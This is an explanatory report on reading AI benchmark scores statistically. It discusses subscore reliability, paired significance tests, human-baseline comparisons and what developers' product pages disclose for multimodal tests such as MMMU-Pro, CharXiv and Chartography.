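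Subscores often have no added value. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied the criterion to 25 exams in use. According to Sinharay and colleagues, 16 had no subscore with added value. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, but only some of their subscores had added value. In simulations, subscores needed roughly 20 questions each to have added value, and their correlations with each other, corrected for noise, had to be below about 0.85.

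Sinharay and colleagues also show the risk of acting on subscores based on few questions. They divided the mathematics and science parts of the teachers' exam into three roughly equivalent forms with 10 questions per subject. On one form, 6,035 candidates scored in about the bottom quarter in science, and a school might have given them extra lessons. On the other two forms, 34% and 49% of those candidates scored above the bottom quarter.

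### A general factor in model scores

A total score may be enough if models that do well on one kind of question also do well on the others. Xie, Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, 2026). The median correlation between models' scores across pairs of its 56 subjects was 0.916.

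They then estimated each model's general ability and its ability in each subject. Their measure of disagreement between the two is the share of the spread in a subject, in standard deviations, that general ability doesn't explain. The median across subjects is 11%, and the figure for professional psychology is almost zero. But for college mathematics it is 75%, and the ranking of models in that subject correlates at only 0.442 with the general ranking.

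A shortage of questions doesn't seem to explain the exceptions, since college physics has the fewest, 91, yet its ranking correlates at 0.928 with the general one. The near-perfect agreement elsewhere comes partly from the method, which pulls each subject's estimates towards the general ability. About 98% of the models are community-made variants of a fairly small set of originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

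Results are similar for newer models on harder questions. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models on 428 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test with eight subject areas. They also simulated models with a single ability to measure how much apparent structure chance alone produces. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, compared with an average of 3.1% in the simulations. The analysis would have detected distinct abilities with a correlation of 0.8 about 79% of the time.

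Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities, but one of their results suggests otherwise. The median correlation between models' scores in two subjects was 0.43. Simulations that assumed a single ability gave 0.68 on average, and only 0.6% of them gave a value as low as 0.43. Models evidently have some strengths and weaknesses by subject, even if the subject labels don't sort the questions neatly.

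### Better tests for a gap

Some of the noise comes from poor comparisons, and researchers can remove it. When two models answer the same questions, the hard questions tend to lower both scores, so much of the sampling noise cancels out. The standard error of the difference is then

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation),

where SE_A and SE_B are the models' standard errors and the correlation is between their scores on each question. With 128 questions, scores near 60% and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 6.1 to 4.3 points.

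The same logic applies when one model answers each question in two forms. Suppose that out of 128 questions, a model gets 20 right only when the table comes as text and 8 right only when it comes as an image. McNemar's test, which Lyu and colleagues used in their false-statement experiment, uses only these 28 questions. The test statistic is (20 − 8)² ÷ 28 = 5.1, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. An unpaired comparison, with its 12-point margin, could not have ruled out chance as the cause of this 9.4-point gap.

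A comparison between table questions and different questions about text has no such pairs. Matched-form experiments therefore need fewer questions to detect a gap.

Asking the same question several times also reduces noise, but only the part that comes from variation in the model's answers. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because the choice of questions also adds noise. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions under plausible assumptions. A benchmark with this precision in each of 20 strata would need over 19,000.

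The simplest standard correction for testing many strata, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 strata, each test must be significant at the 0.25% level, and the margin of error on a 60% score from 128 questions grows from 8.5 to 13 points. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps at 5%. Researchers can also avoid the problem by naming the expected gap before testing, or by looking for gaps in half of the questions and checking them in the other half.

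Some gaps found by controlled experiments are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, such as the 24.6 points between descriptive and comparative table questions in VELD-QA. If the roughly 540 table questions are split evenly over three types, a gap would have to be about 16 points to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, ignoring clustering. By the same standard, differences of two or three points between groups of this size are not evidence of a real gap.

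### Longer tests and shrunken scores

Exam subscores are often unreliable because people can answer only so many questions in a sitting, a limit benchmarks don't have. Suppose models' true scores on chart questions average 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The table shows what happens to a model that scores 80%, assuming the standard error is about the same for every model and the total has almost no noise.

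| Chart questions | Standard error | Reliability | Shrunken estimate | Chart score has added value if its true correlation with the total is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 points | 0.44 | 68.9% | 0.67 |
| 128 | 4.3 points | 0.77 | 75.5% | 0.88 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.93 | 78.6% | 0.96 |

With 500 questions, the chart score is worth reporting even if it is closely related to the total. The exam results are therefore strong evidence against breaking scores down into tiny groups of questions, but much weaker evidence against splitting a large benchmark into three or four groups.

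Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of only 2 points, 500 questions give a reliability of about 0.45, no higher than 30 questions give for the more varied group. A breakdown that helps compare models in general can therefore be useless for choosing among the top three.

*Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method relies on estimates from a sample without allowing for their sampling error. Sinharay (2019) addressed this weakness with formal tests in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*. It is a problem when the criterion is applied to models, because many benchmark papers test only a few, whereas exams can have thousands of candidates. A finding that a subscore adds nothing could therefore be due to chance.

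Developers can combine a noisy subscore with the total. On the teachers' exam, the combined estimates were more accurate than either the subscore or the total in all four subjects. In science, the measure of accuracy was 0.72 for the subscore, 0.79 for the total and 0.83 for the combination. Xie and colleagues do something similar for models by using results from the other subjects to help estimate each one. In their simulations, this was at least about as accurate as treating the subjects separately or assuming a single ability, and often clearly more accurate.

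On the MMLU data, 271 models ranked more than 1,000 places lower when the ranking assumed a single ability than when it allowed for differences between subjects. This suggests that the differences matter, but 17 of the top 20 models in the latter ranking belong to one series whose unusually high scores users had publicly questioned. If those models had trained on test questions, their uneven scores across subjects may reflect which questions they had seen.

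### Ranking models and predicting answers

High correlations between strata support using an average to rank models, but not using it to predict how often a model will succeed on a given kind of question. If every model scored exactly 25 points lower on charts than on the whole benchmark, the two scores would correlate perfectly, and the total would rank the models correctly on charts. But a model with a total of 80% would get only 55% of chart questions right.

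By Haberman's criterion, the chart score in this example has no added value, since anyone who knows the usual 25-point drop can predict it from the total. But people can only learn the usual drop from a breakdown for at least some models. The criterion applies to whether to report a separate chart score for each model, and doesn't justify hiding that chart questions are harder for all of them.

Correlations below 1 also allow individual models to score far from what their totals predict. If scores on a stratum have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and a correlation of 0.916 with the total, predictions of a model's stratum score from its total are typically off by about 4 points, and by about 8 or more for one model in 20.

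The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Mixing very weak and very strong models easily produces a high correlation, because the strong ones score higher on everything. Buyers usually choose between models of similar strength, where the general factor helps least. For example, the three WikiMixQA models with nearly equal totals ranked in opposite orders on two-table and two-chart questions, though three models can't establish a pattern.

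The evidence for a general factor in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam also comes entirely from text. It may not carry over to a split between text and images, because a multimodal model can combine a strong language model with a weak visual encoder, or the reverse.

### Harder questions or a weaker ability

A gap too large for chance may still come from harder questions. To allow for this, researchers can subtract the gap in people's scores from the gap in the model's, a method called difference-in-differences. For text and image questions it is

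(model's text score − model's image score) − (people's text score − people's image score).

On MultiModalQA, the AutoRouting system's score drops 16.5 points more than people's on cross-modal questions. In Humanity's First Exam, people did better on vision than on mathematics and symbols, while models did worse, and the two differences add up to 23 points.

The result can depend on the scale. Suppose people score 98% on text and 95% on images, and a model scores 80% and 65%. In percentage points, the model loses 15 and people lose 3, so the model seems to have a special problem with images. But people's error rate rises by a factor of 2.5, from 2% to 5%, while the model's rises by a factor of only 1.75, from 20% to 35%. Neither scale is clearly right, so the method works best on questions that people sometimes get wrong. In Humanity's First Exam, both scales lead to the same conclusion.

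Human scores also depend on how researchers collect them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on visual question-answering benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one gave a time limit for its human participants. The study then measured how much such details affect human scores, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with each question reduced to two answer options. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

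| Accuracy of online participants | Question only after the image | Question also before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown as long as wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who had a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who knew the question and took their time.

Viewing conditions also affect some benchmarks more than others, which is a bigger problem for difference-in-differences. From the hardest condition to the easiest, human accuracy rose by 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a caption fits a picture, and by 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, which asks about real-world scenes. A difference-in-differences between these two benchmarks would shift by almost 18 points with the viewing condition, with no change in the models' answers.

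Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, since this is closest to how models are tested. Even then, people scored 60.6% on V*, which asks about small details in large images, compared with a published human score of about 99%. The details may have been impossible to make out on a fixed-size screen without zoom. A human score lowered by such a display limit would make the questions look intrinsically hard and could hide a model's weakness.

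HumanVQA has only image questions, so it can't be used to compare text with images, but it does allow a difference-in-differences between models and people across answer formats. On 192 questions, restoring the original two to five options lowered the mean score of the 14 models that combine vision with a language model from 74.9% to 56.5%. People who saw the question first and had unlimited time fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, so only 2.6 points of the models' 18.4-point drop could reflect a weakness specific to them at choosing between many options. Much of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, because the chance of guessing right fell from 50% to about 25%.

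Similar averages can also hide different mistakes. On 18 questions, all eleven of the stronger language-model-based systems answered correctly, but at most half of the participants did, even in the easiest condition. Every model also missed some questions that most people got right. How hard a question is for people is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how hard it should be for a model.

Researchers can instead match individual questions, for example by comparing text and image questions that people find equally hard. Noise in the human scores can bias this comparison, especially when few people answer each question. HumanVQA has only four to nine online responses per question in each condition. Suppose people average 90% on text questions and 70% on image questions, and a researcher picks questions from both groups with observed scores near 80%. The chosen text questions will tend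 to be easier than they look, because some scored low by chance, and the chosen image questions will tend to be harder than they look. A model could then do worse on the image questions without being especially weak at images. Shrinking each question's human score towards its own group's mean before matching would reduce this bias.

Presenting the same question in two forms avoids having to match different questions, but one form may still be harder for everyone, as a blurred scan is. Testing people on both forms as well would show how much of the model's drop in accuracy is due to the blur.

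## What developers report, and how to read it

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results for one chart-reading test, Chartography. Fable 5.2 scores 73.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.0%. The page gives no breakdown, number of questions or margin of error, so readers can't tell which kinds of chart the models misread, or whether Fable's 0.9-point lead over Gemini is more than chance. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, the test would need more than 9,000 independent questions for a lead that small to be statistically significant.

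### Two product pages from autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, has no row for questions about charts or documents. The closest rows are ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a computer screen, and BenchCAD, which is about computer-aided design. The table compares what the two pages disclose about these scores.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
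|---|---|---|
| Closest scores to multimodal question answering | Chartography 73.4% | ScreenSpot-Pro 92.7%, BenchCAD 95.9% |
| Breakdown | No | No |
| Number of questions | No | No |
| Margin of error | No | No |
| Score without the image | No | No |
| Prompts | No | No |
| Tools | None | None for ScreenSpot-Pro, not stated for BenchCAD |
| Reasoning effort | Highest available, with marked exceptions | Whichever level scored best |

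A developer may have published a detail elsewhere even if the table marks it "no." Anthropic refers readers to a longer system card for its methods, and the comparison doesn't examine system cards. It also doesn't examine Google's documents for Gemini 4, OpenAI's for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, or Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's rule of reporting the best effort level can raise a score slightly even when effort makes no difference. If a model had the same true score at five levels, and its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Anthropic mostly avoids this by fixing the level in advance, but it makes an exception for the coding test FrontierCode, where it reports the second-highest level. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) points out that the highest level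 cost more and scored lower on that test.

The two companies also publish different scores for the same model on the same test. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% on OpenAI's page and 68.1% on Anthropic's. That 3.5-point difference is larger than either of Fable 5.2's leads on Chartography, though Terminal-Bench Science isn't an image test. The difference could come from different software around the model, different effort levels or chance.

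Some reported scores combine image questions with text-only ones. Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, where about 14% of the questions have images. If Anthropic used the full set, the model's score on the image questions could be anywhere from 0 to 100% given that total.

### MMMU-Pro

Google's results table for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, included two image benchmarks that already contain a split, MMMU-Pro and CharXiv.

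Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* from an earlier set of college-level questions with images. They removed questions that text-only models could answer and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They presented each of the 1,730 remaining questions in two versions. In the standard version, the model gets the question and options as text, along with the image. In the vision-only version, it gets one screenshot or photograph that contains all three.

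MMMU-Pro's standard and vision-only versions form a matched experiment, but the overall score is the plain mean of the two, which hides the gap between them. In Yue and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 54.0% on the standard version and 49.7% on the vision-only one. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell much further, from 38.0% to 24.0%.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0%, according to timkellogg.me's (2025) transcription of Google's table. If this is the mean of the two versions, the score on either one could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

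The total also doesn't show how much of the score depends on seeing the image. Only the standard version can be tested without the image, because in the vision-only version the question is part of the image. Asadi and colleagues measured a score of 48% for GPT-5.1 without images, but they used questions with four options, so it isn't a suitable baseline for the usual MMMU-Pro score.

Leading models now score around 90% on MMMU Pro. On September 1, 2026, the top three models on the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent evaluator, were Claude Fable 5.1 (90.64%), Claude Opus 5 (89.88%) and Claude Fable 5 (89.31%). Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

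Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds "±0.74" to that model's 89.31%. This is almost exactly one standard error for 1,730 questions:

√(0.8931 × 0.1069 ÷ 1,730) = 0.0074, or 0.74 points.

The match suggests that the 95% margin is about 1.5 points, twice the printed figure, and that the calculation used 1,730 questions, not the 3,460 in the two versions together. The top three models are only 1.3 points apart, so their order could be due to chance, although a paired comparison of their answers might still show a real difference.

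### CharXiv

*CharXiv*, by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), uses 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart has four descriptive questions, such as how an axis is labeled, and one reasoning question, which requires combining information from across the chart. Developers often report only the reasoning score.

Older results show how much the two scores can differ:

| | Descriptive | Reasoning | All questions pooled |
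|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| People | 92.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

The pooled column is a recalculation that gives descriptive questions four fifths of the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost equal on descriptive questions and 13 points apart on reasoning, but their pooled scores differ by only 2.5 points.

Reporting only the reasoning score leaves out the easier questions, so it doesn't make a model look better, but it also omits evidence of why the model fails. A model that scores low on both kinds of question probably has trouble reading charts, whereas one that scores low only on reasoning more likely has trouble using what it reads.

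Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 88.9% on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% and 89.9%, so with tools it beat the newer models without them. Tools cut the newer models' lead from 8.4 points to 3.6, so comparing CharXiv scores means little unless both models had the same tools.

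Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards. Agentpedia attributes the CharXiv result to Mythos 5 and notes that image tasks with a lot of biology can trigger Fable 5's safeguards. A biologist using Fable 5 might therefore get worse results than they would expect from the score.

News reports can omit the name of the split. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that GPT-5.2 had "correctly interpreted 88.7% of the charts" in CharXiv's dataset. In fact, the model correctly answered 88.7% of the reasoning questions, and each chart has only one. A model could answer that question correctly and still misread other parts of the chart.

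### One model on several vision tests

Even a full breakdown of CharXiv would cover only charts from scientific papers. Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of dense professional documents, according to Agentpedia, and 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro, whose questions are about Treasury bulletins. These results show that a high chart score doesn't predict a high score on every kind of document. Because the tests also differ in difficulty, the gaps between scores don't measure Fable 5's relative skill at charts and documents.

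Anthropic called Fable 5 "the new state-of-the-art model for tasks involving vision" at its launch. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, disputes this in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*. The company tested the model on 67 visual tasks based on real-world images, including counting objects and finding defects. Fable 5 completed 50 of them, or 74.6%, and came tenth.

Roboflow's test also has only 67 tasks, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way, and Fable 5's true rank could be well above or below tenth. The low rank is a reason to doubt that Fable 5 leads on every visual task, but it doesn't contradict the CharXiv score, because reading a number off a scientific figure and spotting a defect in a photograph are different tasks.

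### The proposal to publish every result

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that researchers should break scores down by features of the questions that are likely to affect performance. They also wanted researchers to publish the result for each test item, so that others could look for patterns without rerunning the system.

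A file of per-question results for MMMU-Pro would need only 3,460 rows per run, each with a question number, version, subject and mark. Readers could then calculate the score on each version and see how often a model solves a question in only one of them. They could also run a paired comparison of two models, or weight the subjects to suit their work.

Splitting an average by question type or modality needs no extra runs, because a developer who has computed the average already has the marks for each question. The benchmark's builders only have to label the questions once. Extra runs cost money, though a blind run, which leaves out the document, can be cheap. In VELD-QA, GPT-5.4 received an average of 105 input tokens per question without the document and 2,931 with the gold pages, so a blind run would add about 4% to the input. A blind run would save less with a model that reasons at length,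 because much of that model's cost comes from output.

Publishing results could also leak test questions into training data, which would make later scores unreliable. This is a strong reason to keep a private benchmark's questions and answers secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the mark for each question. A developer could publish an ID, category and mark for each question, and let a few outside researchers inspect the questions. Readers could then reweight the scores and make paired comparisons, but they couldn't check whether the categories were right. If a benchmark is already public, publishing the marks adds little risk.

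Breakdowns also give developers more chances to pick a result that looks good only by luck. Publishing results for all of the benchmark's original categories would limit this, and item-level results would let outsiders try other splits. Developers can already choose which benchmarks and rivals to include. By Franzen's count, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 leads on 13 of the 15 score lines in Anthropic's comparison. Seven of those 13 have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, possibly because it was still in limited release at the time.

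Most readers also want a single number, and research on exam subscores shows that a breakdown can add noise without adding information. These are good reasons to keep the average on the front page, but developers can still publish the file of marks behind it, since readers who don't need the file can ignore it. Researchers can use the marks to test whether a category score adds information beyond the total.

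### Six checks on one score

Sourati and colleagues published enough about VELD-QA to show how a reader can check a reported score, in this case Claude Opus 5.5's 81.7% when it receives the gold pages.

1. What does the score average? It averages marks, with half a mark for a partly correct answer. The share of fully correct answers could therefore be anywhere from 63.4% to 81.7%. At the lower end, every other answer would be partly correct.

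2. What are the weights? Every question counts equally, and the published counts imply that about 28% of the test questions are on charts, 37% on tables and 35% on complex layouts. Tables are the hardest group for every model, so a test with more of them would give a lower total.

3. Which questions are in the test? They concern English PDFs that were created digitally. The collectors left out slides and documents made up mainly of images, and they looked for clear charts and clearly delineated tables. Each question is about a single document. Scanned pages, or questions that span several reports, could be harder.

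4. What is the blind score? It is 21.4%, so the gold pages add 60.3 points. Guessing probably inflates the chart scores much more than the table scores.

5. How uncertain is the score? With 1,452 questions, the simple formula gives a margin of about 2 points either way. Sourati and colleagues calculate their own intervals by redrawing the set of documents at random 10,000 times, which allows for several questions about the same document. Claude Opus 5.5's half-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 is too small to be evidence that it is better.

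6. How close is the test to the intended use? People who ask about a long report don't usually know which pages contain the answer. With three pages chosen by a retrieval system, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74.9%, which is a better starting point for estimating how a search-based product would perform.

Anthropic's page answers almost none of these questions for Chartography. It does specify that the models had no tools, which helps with the last check.

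### Reweighting for financial reports

A user can go further by replacing the benchmark's mix of questions with their own. Suppose 70% of an analyst's questions are about tables in financial reports and 30% are about pages with complex layouts in the same reports. With retrieved pages, the nine models in VELD-QA average 17.1% on the tables and 77.8% on the layouts. The reweighted score is

0.7 × 17.1 + 0.3 × 77.8 = 35.3%.

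The same models average about 63% over all the test questions with retrieved pages, but the analyst should expect much lower scores. Better retrieval would help only somewhat. Even with gold pages, the models average 28.9% on the tables and about 87% on the layouts, for a reweighted score of about 46%.

The 35% is a rough guide. It averages over nine models, including the weak Gemma 3 12B, while the analyst would probably use one of the better ones. It is hard to predict how much that would help. GPT-5.4 scored 78.8% with gold pages on the questions that Sourati and colleagues used to compare systems, well above the nine-model average of about 71%, but it scored 27.7% on financial tables, slightly below the average. GPT-5.4 ran without extended reasoning, so a newer model that reasons at length could do considerably better.

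The weights are uncertain too. Moving 10% of the questions from tables to layouts raises the estimate by about 6 points. If the analyst estimated the 70% share from a random sample of 100 past questions, the true share could easily be 9 points higher or lower, which would change the estimate by more than 5 points. The scores for the two groups also have sampling errors, and a 5-point error in the table score would change the estimate by 3.5 points.

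Finally, the analyst's tables may be easier or harder to read than those in VELD-QA. If they are also available as spreadsheets, the estimate could be far too low, because transcribed tables raised GPT-5.4's score on the financial questions to 68.5%. The 35% also includes half marks for partly correct answers, so the useful share may be smaller if the analyst needs fully correct ones. Testing the chosen model on 100 of the analyst's own questions would avoid most of these problems, though the result would still have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.
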